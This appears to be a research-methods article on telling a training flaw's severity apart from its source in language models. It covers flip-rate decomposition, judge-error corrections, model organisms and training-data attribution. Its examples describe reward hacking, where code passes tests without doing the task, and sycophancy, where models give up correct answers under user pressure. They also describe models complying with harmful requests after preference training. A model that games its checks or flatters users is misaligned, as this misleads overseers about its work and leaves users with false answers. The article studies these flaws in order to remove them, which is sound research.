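# Separating the severity of a behavioral flaw from its source in AI safety experiments

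## Training stages, behavioral flaws and the problem of telling severity from source

An alignment intervention is a change that researchers make to an AI model to reduce an unwanted behavior, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. To test an intervention, they apply it to a model that has the behavior and measure how much of the behavior remains. Many of these tests concern language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers train language models in several stages, and a flaw can enter at any of them. Flaws can therefore differ in their source in training as well as in their severity before the intervention. When an intervention works on one flaw and fails on another, either difference may explain the result, and researchers cannot tell which if source and severity vary together in the test.

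### How developers train a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again produces an answer of any length.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over text from the web, books and code, and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make it assign a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models, puts the usual amount of text at between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but continues text without reliably answering questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training models with rewards, gives the example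 of a user who asks a base model for the capital of France. The model may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses token by token. For a prompt x and a response y, the training minimizes −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns to each token of the response. The model learns to imitate a response's flaws along with its merits, so if the example responses flatter the user, the model learns to flatter.

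In preference training, a person or another AI model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these choices. It gives each response a score r, such that the probability of response A beating response B equals σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores, subtracting a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute because it trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In both methods, the comparisons are an imperfect measure of quality. Lambert points out that a model can earn a higher score by being long-winded or by telling users what they want to hear.

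For some tasks, a program can judge the model's output by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at a task, the program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Verma observes that flattery doesn't work on a program, but that the program may be checking the wrong thing.

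*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline of this kind, which the Allen Institute for AI built and opened to the public. The institute pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering, and then trained them on long documents. The version that reasons step by step then went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on a large cluster, and the later stages took about nine. The institute also released checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in training, so that outsiders can measure a behavior after each stage.

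Training stages can overlap. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so its base model had already been trained on text like that used in SFT. Commercial developers may also merge the later stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning process whose rewards combine correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response.

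### Sycophancy, overconfidence and reward hacking

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, define sycophancy as a tendency to flatter and affirm the user and to mirror the user's beliefs, potentially even false ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy more narrowly, as the model endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when it would otherwise recognize the claim as false. In an example from Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a user writes that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 must be 14, since dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, and asks whether this is right. A model is sycophantic if it confirms 14 to this user but gives the correct answer, 7, when the user doesn't suggest one.

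In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of sycophancy. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, and the other is capitulation, in which the model gives a correct answer and then drops it because the user objects. They conclude that the two come from different stages of training.

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. For example, if it answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right, its confidence is 20 points too high. Agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and researchers can assess it from the confidence a model states in words or from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Yao and colleagues treat it as established that models are overconfident after the later training stages.

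Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task that the score is supposed to measure. For example, if a model has to write a function that sorts lists and can see the grading tests, it may write code that returns the expected output for each test without sorting anything. The developer sees a high score, so the failure looks like progress. In one of Verma's training runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

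"Reward hacking" can thus refer to something that happens during training or to a habit of the finished model. A model can have the habit without having gone through that process. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on examples of cheating, and the resulting models cheat on tests even though no faulty reward was involved.

### Severity, source and model organisms

The severity of a flaw is how large it is on a stated measure and set of prompts, before any intervention. "Sycophantic on 20% of prompts" describes severity only if the reader knows which prompts were used and what counted as sycophantic. The choice of measure also matters, because a model that gives in to users less often may have been more confident in its answers to begin with, rather than less sycophantic.

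The source of a flaw is the training stage, data or reward that would have changed the flaw if it had been different. Calling preference training the source of a model's sycophancy means that the model would have been more or less sycophantic with different preference data, or with none. A flaw can have several sources, since SFT may establish a habit that preference training then strengthens.

Researchers seldom know the source of a flaw that arose in ordinary training, which is one reason they create flaws on purpose. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where scientists study other species partly to understand humans. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argued for the method when they believed the field had almost no empirical evidence about its most worrying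 failures, such as a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. They proposed producing such failures in the laboratory and finding out which techniques remove them.

Their proposal included a scale of realism. At the bottom, researchers explicitly train or prompt a model to misbehave, which proves only that it can. Further up, the behavior emerges in a setup that makes it likely, and then in training that resembles normal practice. At the top, it emerges despite training designed to discourage it. Most model organisms sit low on this scale. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers typically create them by fine-tuning an existing model on a narrow dataset about the intended behavior. The flaw in a typical model organism therefore has a source that few flaws in released assistants share.

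### What a single comparison leaves open

Suppose a laboratory tries to reduce sycophancy in two models by briefly training them further on dialogues in which an assistant politely corrects a mistaken user. Model A is a model organism that researchers fine-tuned on examples of flattery, and its sycophancy rate on a test is 20%. Model B became sycophantic during preference training, and its rate is 60%. The intervention lowers Model A's rate to 4%, where it was before the fine-tuning on flattery, and Model B's rate to 56%.

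The intervention may remove sycophancy that came from fine-tuning but fail on sycophancy that came from preference training. Preference training scores whole responses to a wide variety of prompts, so a habit it rewarded could be more widespread, and harder to undo, than one copied from a narrow set of examples. If so, the intervention would have failed on Model B even if the model's sycophancy rate had been 20%.

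But Model B's flaw was also three times as common. On most of the prompts where a mildly sycophantic model goes wrong, the flattering response may be only slightly more probable than the honest one, so a small shift in probability is enough to reverse the order. In a severely sycophantic model, the flattering response may be much more probable, so the same shift changes few answers. If this is the explanation, a fine-tuned flaw that began at 60% would have been just as hard to reduce, and the remedy is more of the same intervention.

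The two models may also have different flaws that share a name. For example, Model A may defer to false claims in the prompt, while Model B may give in when a user objects. Dialogues that teach a model to correct a user's opening claim might do little to stop it from giving in to objections, whichever training stage produced that flaw.

Finally, the two models that received the flaws, called host models, differed in size, abilities and training history. A model can correct a user only if it can produce the right answer. If Model B is worse at the subject matter of the test, the new dialogues will have taught it a way of correcting people that it can rarely use.

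### Why more prompts do not settle the question

Testing on more prompts makes each measured rate more precise. The margin of error around Model B's starting rate of 60% is about ten percentage points with 100 prompts and about one with 10,000. But the competing explanations are all consistent with the same starting rate, so measuring it more precisely does not help to choose between them.

A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Let S be the starting rate in percentage points, and let P be 1 for a flaw from preference training and 0 for a flaw from fine-tuning. Leave kind and host model aside, and suppose that the fall in the rate follows a simple rule:

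fall = 16 + b(S − 20) + cP

Here b is the effect of each additional point of severity, and c is the effect of the source. Model A, with S = 20 and P = 0, fell by 16 points, which fixes the constant. Model B, with S = 60 and P = 1, fell by 4 points, which gives 40b + c = −12. Infinitely many pairs of b and c satisfy this equation because it has two unknowns. The table shows three of these pairs and the results each predicts for two models the laboratory did not test.

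| Explanation | b | c | Fine-tuned flaw starting at 60% | Preference-trained flaw starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | −0.3 | 0 | falls to 56% | falls to 4% |
| Source alone | 0 | −12 | falls to 44% | falls to 16% |
| Severity, partly offset by source | −0.4 | +4 | stays at 60% | falls to 0% |

Every row reproduces the laboratory's two results exactly, so we cannot tell from them even the direction of the source effect. In the last row, a flaw from preference training is easier to remove than a fine-tuned flaw of equal severity. This problem is called confounding, and more data from Models A and B cannot resolve it as long as each source appears at only one severity. Testing a fine-tuned flaw at 60% severity would distinguish all three rows. The kind of flaw and the host model add two more unknowns, and in the example they also change whenever the source does.

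The laboratory could try to create some overlap in severity by comparing prompts on which Model B is only mildly sycophantic with prompts on which Model A is similarly sycophantic. But the prompts that rarely draw flattery from Model B may be the easy questions, or those on a particular topic, which would replace the old confounder with a new one. The simple rule is also an assumption. Equal falls in percentage points are not equal changes on other scales, such as log-odds, so the size of an apparent effect of severity can depend on the scale.

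### What depends on the answer

A developer who wants to remove a flaw has to decide where in training to act. If Model B's flaw persisted because it was severe, the developer can apply the same intervention for longer. If it persisted because of its source, it may be better to change the preference data and repeat preference training. Yang and colleagues find that sycophancy is already well established before preference training begins, and warn that repairs aimed only at that stage may be insufficient. The time lost to a wrong diagnosis depends on which stages have to be repeated. For Olmo 3's larger model, repeating everything after the base model would take about nine days at the original pace, and starting again from pretraining would take about eight weeks.

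OpenAI faced a version of this decision in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and adjustments to memory and data freshness. Each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem in combination, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28, three days after completing the rollout. A developer can roll back every suspect change without knowing which ones caused the flaw, but needs to know this to keep the useful changes and drop only the harmful ones.

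Whether an intervention's effect depends mainly on a flaw's severity or on its source also determines how far a result on a model organism applies to a released assistant. Hubinger and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposal: an artificial flaw may arise through a different mechanism from a natural one, so an intervention that works on the artificial flaw may fail on the natural one. They recommended building organisms by many methods and looking for conclusions that hold across them. If the effect depends mainly on severity, an organism with the right severity is a fair substitute for a model with the natural flaw, however it was made. If the effect depends on source, experiments on a fine-tuned organism may reveal little about sycophancy that came from pretraining or from human ratings.

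Research on detecting flaws, rather than removing them, gives some reason to think that severity is only part of the answer. Szablewski and colleagues call the strength of the trained behavior "a central confounder" when researchers compare model organisms from different training methods. Even after adjusting their organisms to show the behavior at similar rates, they found large differences in how easily tools that inspect a model's internals could detect it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe two organisms that both show the trained behavior 71% of the time. One responds normally in ordinary conversation, while the other repeats itself. An intervention could easily affect these two models differently, even though they are equally severe by the usual measure.

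## Measuring how severe a flaw is

The severity of a flaw can mean how often it appears, how extreme each instance is, how many situations trigger it, how hard it is to remove, or how much harm it does. Two flaws can match in one of these respects and differ in the rest, so researchers who compare flaws "of equal severity" have to specify what they matched.

### Five meanings of severity

Frequency is the share of responses that show the flaw, and extremity is how pronounced the flaw is in a given response. Bloom, an Anthropic tool that automatically generates test conversations, can report both. Another language model, the judge, scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The paper *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) mainly reports the share of conversations that score at least 7, but the tool also gives the average score. These two measures can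 rank models in opposite orders. For example, a model that scores 6 every time has a rate of 0% and an average of 6, while a model that scores 10 in a third of conversations and 1 in the rest has a rate of 33% and an average of 4.

Breadth is the range of situations that trigger the flaw. A sycophancy rate of 20% could mean that a model is sycophantic one time in five on every prompt, or every time on a fifth of the prompts. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured how far user pressure moved models' verdicts on each of 240 short moral accounts, and found that models with similar average scores can change their verdicts on different accounts. An intervention that uses examples from a few topics might therefore cover most of one model's weak spots and miss most of another's.

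The harm a flaw does depends on who uses the model and for what. Occasional flattery about drug doses may do more damage than constant flattery about poems. Developers need to know how harmful a flaw is when deciding which to fix first, but harm is a poor guide to how a flaw will respond to training, because the same habit can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

The last candidate, difficulty of removal, is a natural meaning of "severe", but a study that tests removal has to treat it as a result, not as a measure of severity. If a laboratory defines severity as the amount of further training needed to bring sycophancy below 5%, its finding that severe flaws need more training is true by definition. The definition would also conceal any effect of source. If flaws from preference training were harder to remove than fine-tuned flaws of equal frequency, the laboratory would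 record them as more severe, and adjusting for severity would then erase the difference.

### Firmness, push and flips

A common measure of how often a model is sycophantic is the flip rate, the share of answers it changes when a user suggests a different one. Yao and colleagues show that this rate combines how firmly the model held its original answer with how far the suggestion moved it.

They put each multiple-choice question to a model twice, once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability that the model assigns to each letter. To study sycophancy, they take the questions that the model answers correctly on its own and have the suggestion name a wrong option. Let a be the model's own answer, x the suggested one, p₀ the probabilities without the suggestion and p the probabilities with it. Then:

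firmness = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

remaining lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = firmness − remaining lead

Firmness is the log-odds of the model's answer against the suggested one. At 0 the two answers are equally probable, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Push is how much the suggestion lowers these log-odds.

A flip occurs when x becomes the model's most probable answer. The remaining lead of a over x is then zero or negative. Since the push equals the firmness minus the remaining lead, a flip requires push ≥ firmness. A push that large does not always produce a flip, because with more than two options a third answer may be more probable than both.

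The table applies this to a base model and a post-trained model (one that has been through the later training stages) answering a question with two options.

| | Firmness | Push | Remaining lead | Probability of own answer | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% → 38% | Yes |
| Post-trained model | 5 | 3 | 2 | 99% → 88% | No |

The base model counts as sycophantic and the post-trained model as robust when measured by flip rate, although the suggestion shifted the post-trained model's log-odds twice as much.

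Real models show a similar pattern. Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied a model's lead by about two to twenty, depending on the family and the dataset. Accuracy rose far less, by a few points on three of the four datasets and by up to 17 points on the fourth. When the suggestion came with the question, the post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, but the suggestion pushed them no less. A lower flip rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users have less influence.

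The researchers rank the questions a model knows by firmness, divide them into five bands of equal size, and calculate the average push and the flip rate within each band. For a single model, this shows how the effects of two suggestions differ on the same questions at similar firmness. Bands from two models may not match, because the loosest fifth of a post-trained model's answers may be firmer than most of its base model's. The researchers therefore plot each band at its median firmness and compare the models at the same firmness. Where the ranges do not overlap, the data cannot show which model is easier to move.

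Some of the push has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any option, but it produced between half and all of the push that a professor's endorsement did. A study of deference should subtract the effect of merely mentioning an option.

### Whether a larger push means more influence

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) applied a similar decomposition to 56 open models under 13 kinds of social pressure. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same questions. Instruction tuning raised the median lead of the true answer by 10.75 units, and the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The push also grew, by a median of 2.67 units.

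The tuned models' larger push is hard to interpret because their log-odds were on a larger scale, with leads spread 3.9 times as widely. If training only multiplied all of a model's log-odds by four, its firmness and push would both quadruple, but its answers would stay the same. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's push by the spread of its own leads, they could no longer detect a difference in push between base and tuned models. The gain in firmness shrank but remained clear.

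In the table's example, the suggestion moved the post-trained model twice as far in log-odds as the base model, but it removed only 60% of the post-trained model's lead, compared with 150% of the base model's. The raw push is the right measure for predicting flips, since a flip depends on raw log-odds. The adjusted push is better for testing whether training changed how much weight a model gives to users. It makes sense to report both.

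The median lead can also be misleading, because only answers with a small enough lead can flip. When the pressure was a bribe, tuning produced the same large gain in median lead but hardly changed the flip rate. It prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones.

### What else a flip rate combines

Developers of closed models often do not release the probabilities needed to calculate firmness. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) estimated firmness for eleven such models by asking each moral question 21 times and recording how often the answers agreed. They then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback. A fairly confident opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when a model's own answers were nearly evenly split than when all 21 agreed. But there were so many unanimous questions that they still accounted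 for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by the opinion.

A model's overall rate of switching answers depends on the mix of questions. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B switched answers on 7% of the economics questions where its repeated answers all agreed and on 77% of the others, where it was uncertain. It was rarely uncertain, so its overall rate was 10%. On a test where it was uncertain about half the questions, the same two rates would average 42%.

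Repeated sampling is a coarse substitute for measuring log-odds. Guo and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from the open models. If a model gave the same answer every time and later switched, they called the switch "pure sycophancy". On a two-option question, a model with a log-odds lead of 5 gives the same answer 100 times in a row about half the time. The unanimous group can therefore include leads of both 5 and 15, even though a lead of 15 withstands much more pressure.

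Measured severity also depends on the kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang compared users who assert the opposite verdict with users who only challenge the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). An opposing opinion raised the flip rate of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini by 38 points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A model organism that matches a natural flaw under one kind of pressure may differ greatly from it under the other.

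Finally, some flips are improvements. On arithmetic problems, pushback led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation, and when it did, it usually reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when given an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A plain flip rate counts both behaviors as the same flaw. It also gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its mind, although *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early study of such challenges, considered that behavior undesirable for real users. When a question has a known answer, researchers can avoid both problems by counting switches to the correct answer separately from switches away from it.

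### Ceilings and floors

If a model flatters users on 98% of test prompts, that rate can hardly rise, just as a rate of 2% can hardly fall. Changes in the rate shrink well before these limits. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. Huang and Cai therefore compare individual questions in log-odds, because questions on which a model nearly always or almost never flips its answer would otherwise look insensitive to pressure.

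*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs), reports the log-odds of the sycophantic answer alongside the sycophancy rate. Its two models started with sycophancy rates of 59.7% and 84%, so their rates had different amounts of room to rise or fall.

An observed rate of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers need either the model's token probabilities or prompts that produce an intermediate rate. Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios with middling scores varied most from one run to the next, so prompts with intermediate rates need more repetitions.

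A test's format can push a model's score close to the maximum even when the flaw being measured is less severe. One of the models in *Playing Devil's Advocate* had a 93% bias toward option A. If the sycophantic answer had always been option A, the model would have looked almost completely sycophantic whatever the user believed. The study avoided this by presenting each question with the options in both orders.

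### Errors of model judges

Multiple-choice tests need no judge, which is why Yao and colleagues chose them, but a single letter is a long way from the advice people ask for. To score free-form responses, researchers usually rely on a language model, and its mistakes change the measured severity in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula. Applied to a flaw, let θ be the true rate, q₁ the share of flawed responses that the judge flags and q₀ the share of sound responses that it clears. On average:

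measured rate = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 would turn Model A's true rate of 20% from the previous section into 42%, and Model B's 60% into 66%. The difference between the models would shrink from 40 points to 24. Model A's fall from 20% to 4% would appear as a fall from 42% to about 32%, making a nearly complete repair look modest.

Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

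θ = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For Model A this is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.2, the true rate. To estimate q₀ and q₁, researchers compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses. In one example with these error rates, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labeled responses to estimate the true rate to within about five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same bias affects judges that pick the better of two responses.

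When comparing flaws from different sources, researchers need to estimate the judge's accuracy separately for each model. A judge may catch the blatant flattery of a model organism more often than the subtler flattery of a released assistant. The organism's flaw would then appear more severe even if both models flattered users equally often, and applying the same correction to both would not remove the error.

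Researchers often skip such checks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, repeats the concern that studies typically use judges that nobody has validated against human perception. Gupta and colleagues compared their judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the best one reached a rank correlation of 0.86. But correlation alone is not enough, because a judge that scored every transcript one point too high would still rank them perfectly while raising every 6 to the threshold of 7.

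### The same measure at every training stage

Tracing a flaw through training means testing base models, which may not follow the test's instructions. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter once the user had replied, so the researchers left it out of that part of the study. The Mistral base model gave no letter in up to a tenth of cases on some tests. Counting these responses as resistance to the user makes the base model look more robust than it is, and discarding them may leave an unrepresentative set of questions.

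Huang and Cai designed their test so the same conversation would work at 741 checkpoints. They marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which base models can read, and used questions with known answers to identify checkpoints that did not understand the task. They also wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so every checkpoint started from the same position. As a control, the user sometimes made a neutral remark instead of objecting. At one pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-3, the average probability of changing the verdict after the neutral remark was 46%, close to random guessing. Without the control, the study would have recorded this as a high rate of sycophancy.

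A test's format can affect the result as much as training does. Yao and colleagues found that the released Mistral model had a typical lead of 5 to 8 units when questions were in plain text and 14 to 16 when they were in its chat format. A researcher who tested a base model in plain text and its descendant in chat format would attribute the whole difference to training, including the part caused by the format. The answer format matters too. Huang and Zhang found that a mild challenge raised Haiku 4.5's flip rate by 22 points when it replied freely, but by only 4 when it had to answer yes or no.

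The questions should also stay the same across checkpoints. Later checkpoints may answer more questions correctly, but the additional questions are probably harder and the models' answers to them less firm. De Marez and colleagues therefore compare two models only on questions where both prefer the true answer before any pressure.

### A minimum set of measures

Huang and Zhang conclude that a flip rate needs to be reported with the type of pressure, the answer format, a control without pressure, a breakdown by firmness and, where a true answer exists, the direction of the flips. Comparing interventions across sources also requires measuring extremity, breadth and the judge's error rates. The table lists a minimum set of measures for sycophancy and a possible equivalent for reward hacking, while overconfidence has its own measures.

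| What to report before the intervention | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency against a control | Flip rate with and without pressure, for each type of pressure, with separate counts of corrections and capitulations | Share of attempts that cheat, on tasks with and without a loophole |
| Strength behind the frequency | Firmness and push, raw and adjusted for spread, with flip rates at equal firmness | How often the model cheats over repeated attempts at the same task, and how often it can solve the task honestly |
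| Extremity | Average score and share above a fixed threshold | How much of the task the model leaves undone |
| Breadth | Share of questions and topics on which the model gives way | Share of task types on which it cheats |
| Measurement error | Judge's q₀ and q₁ for each model, and share of unusable responses | The same, or the error rate of the program that detects cheating |

Each figure also needs a margin of error that fits the claim. De Marez and colleagues found that the flip rate fell by seven points after instruction tuning. That fall is well outside the margin of error if the only uncertainty is which questions they asked, but within it if the 23 pairs of models are treated as a sample of all such pairs, because tuning made some of the smaller models flip more. Similarly, a study with one model organism for each source cannot show how much another organism from the same source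 would differ.

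## Finding which training stage caused a flaw

Measuring a flaw at every checkpoint shows when it grew, but to find its source, researchers have to compare the finished model with one whose training differed in a single stage or dataset. They can train the second model or estimate how it would have behaved. The tests range from comparing two existing checkpoints, which takes little compute, to pretraining several models from scratch.

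### Source as a counterfactual

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage as the difference between two outcomes. For a flaw, this is:

effect of the stage = Y(1) − Y(0)

Y(1) is the severity of the flaw in the finished model. Y(0) is the severity the flaw would have had if training had skipped only this stage.

A flaw can grow during a training stage that has no effect on how severe the flaw is in the finished model, because later stages can change it again. Suppose SFT raises a model's sycophancy rate from 10% to 30%, and preference training then brings it to 25%. If preference training would also have brought the rate to 25% without SFT, then SFT made no difference to the finished model's sycophancy, even though the checkpoints show a rise of 20 percentage points during SFT.

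The definition also requires an alternative for comparison. Developers can skip preference training and still have a model that answers questions, but without pretraining they have no model. Anyone who claims that pretraining caused a flaw therefore needs to specify what the model would have been pretrained on instead, such as the same web text without a certain kind of document, or a different collection of text. The effect may differ depending on the alternative.

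Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate Y(0) without it. They record every update during training and calculate approximately how removing some updates would have changed the later ones. They then checked the estimates by retraining small models with a stage skipped. For a three-stage image classifier trained on photographs of faces, the correlation between estimate and result was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of updates that follow the removed ones, although on chest X-rays the last stage had the lowest correlation. It is not yet known whether the method works for large models. The bound suggests it would be least reliable for pretraining, where retraining also takes the most compute.

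### Introducing, amplifying and revealing a flaw

A training stage introduces a flaw if the model had no tendency toward it beforehand. It amplifies a flaw if the model already had it at a lower severity. It reveals a flaw if the model already had the tendency but something, such as an inability to hold a conversation, kept it from showing. The measured rate could rise from 5% to 40% in all three cases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) similarly distinguishes the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the bias observed in its answers.

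Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to tell these cases apart for seven habits of OLMo 3, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They compared the midtrained model with the same model after a short round of SFT. The midtrained model gave usable answers only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the fine-tuned model, so it might have scored low on a habit only because it rambled. When they started its responses with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its scores moved closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some habits the gap closed completely.

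They also took responses from the fully fine-tuned OLMo 3, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had the midtrained model continue them. The midtrained model usually showed the same habit, except when the habit was refusing or validating feelings. Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT taught those two and only elicited most of the others. The test may overstate how much of the behavior was present before SFT, because a partial assistant answer is a strong cue to continue in the same style.

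Other researchers look for the latent tendency inside the model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to write about characters with and without a trait, then took the difference between the average internal activity in the two cases. Adding this difference, called a persona vector, to the model's activity makes the trait stronger. Usable vectors for several traits, including sycophancy and evil, appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still worked on the finished assistant. Later training therefore did not have to build a representation of sycophancy. But a model needs such representations to predict what flatterers and villains in novels will say, whether or not it behaves like them itself, so the finding shows what a model can portray but not which stage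 determines how often it behaves that way.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether fine-tuning depends on such an existing structure. A model fine-tuned on bad advice about one topic may start giving harmful answers about unrelated ones. Nadaf identified a small set of internal directions related to reckless speakers before any such fine-tuning, then blocked them throughout it. The rate of broadly harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. This is better evidence than a vector alone because it shows that the fine-tuning data produced the flaw through something already in the model. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have interfered with the fine-tuning more generally. The structure could also have come from either pretraining or instruction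 tuning, since the starting model had already been through both.

### Comparing checkpoints

The simplest way to test whether a stage caused a flaw is to measure the flaw before and after that stage. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that OLMo-3-7B expressed more safety-related values after SFT and fewer after DPO. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the AI company Goodfire reported a specific case of the drop after DPO in OLMo 2. When certain harmful requests include a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, the SFT checkpoint refuses them but the DPO checkpoint carries them out.

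For the last stage of training, comparing the checkpoints before and after it measures the stage's effect directly, because the earlier checkpoint is the model the developer would have had without that stage. For any earlier stage, the comparison doesn't show how later training would have changed the model if the stage had been skipped. It also doesn't separate the possible causes within a stage. For example, a rise in harmful answers during DPO could come from the preference pairs, the DPO method or the length of training. These limits apply to most of the evidence on where sycophancy comes from, which consists of checkpoint comparisons.

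### Scoring the training data

To find which data within a stage mattered, Goodfire used the model's internal activity. It took prompts that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two responses. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, it then calculated the same difference between the preferred and rejected responses. In most of the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to this average, the preferred response complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused.

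A high score means only that a pair resembles the flaw, so Goodfire repeated DPO with altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it by 78%. These reductions are causal evidence because they come from retraining the model. Sun and colleagues used similar scores to predict how DPO would change a model's values, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results. However, an accurate prediction does not establish that removing the high-scoring data would undo the change.

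Rosser and Lee scored 25,000 SFT examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most habits, this reduced the habit no more than removing examples at random did. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data did not reduce how many answers used bold type. Most of the habits even appeared after training on coding problems alone. Refusal was the exception, since filtering reduced it and training on coding problems alone did not produce it.

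The methods were able to find a concentrated cause. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, the trained model gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model scored highest reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random left it at 13.9%. So when filtering fails to remove a habit, the cause may be spread thinly over the whole dataset, or the training stage may only have revealed something the model already had. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that sycophancy was spread this way across a preference dataset, and that filtering it out meant losing much of the data.

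Scores can also look informative for the wrong reason. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to answer one nonsense word with another, so that the responsible training attempts were known. Methods that compared each training update with the behavior identified the responsible attempts at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking the updates by size alone, which uses no information about the behavior, worked about as well. In a closely matched experiment, retraining without the responsible attempts reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

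### Repeating training with new random seeds

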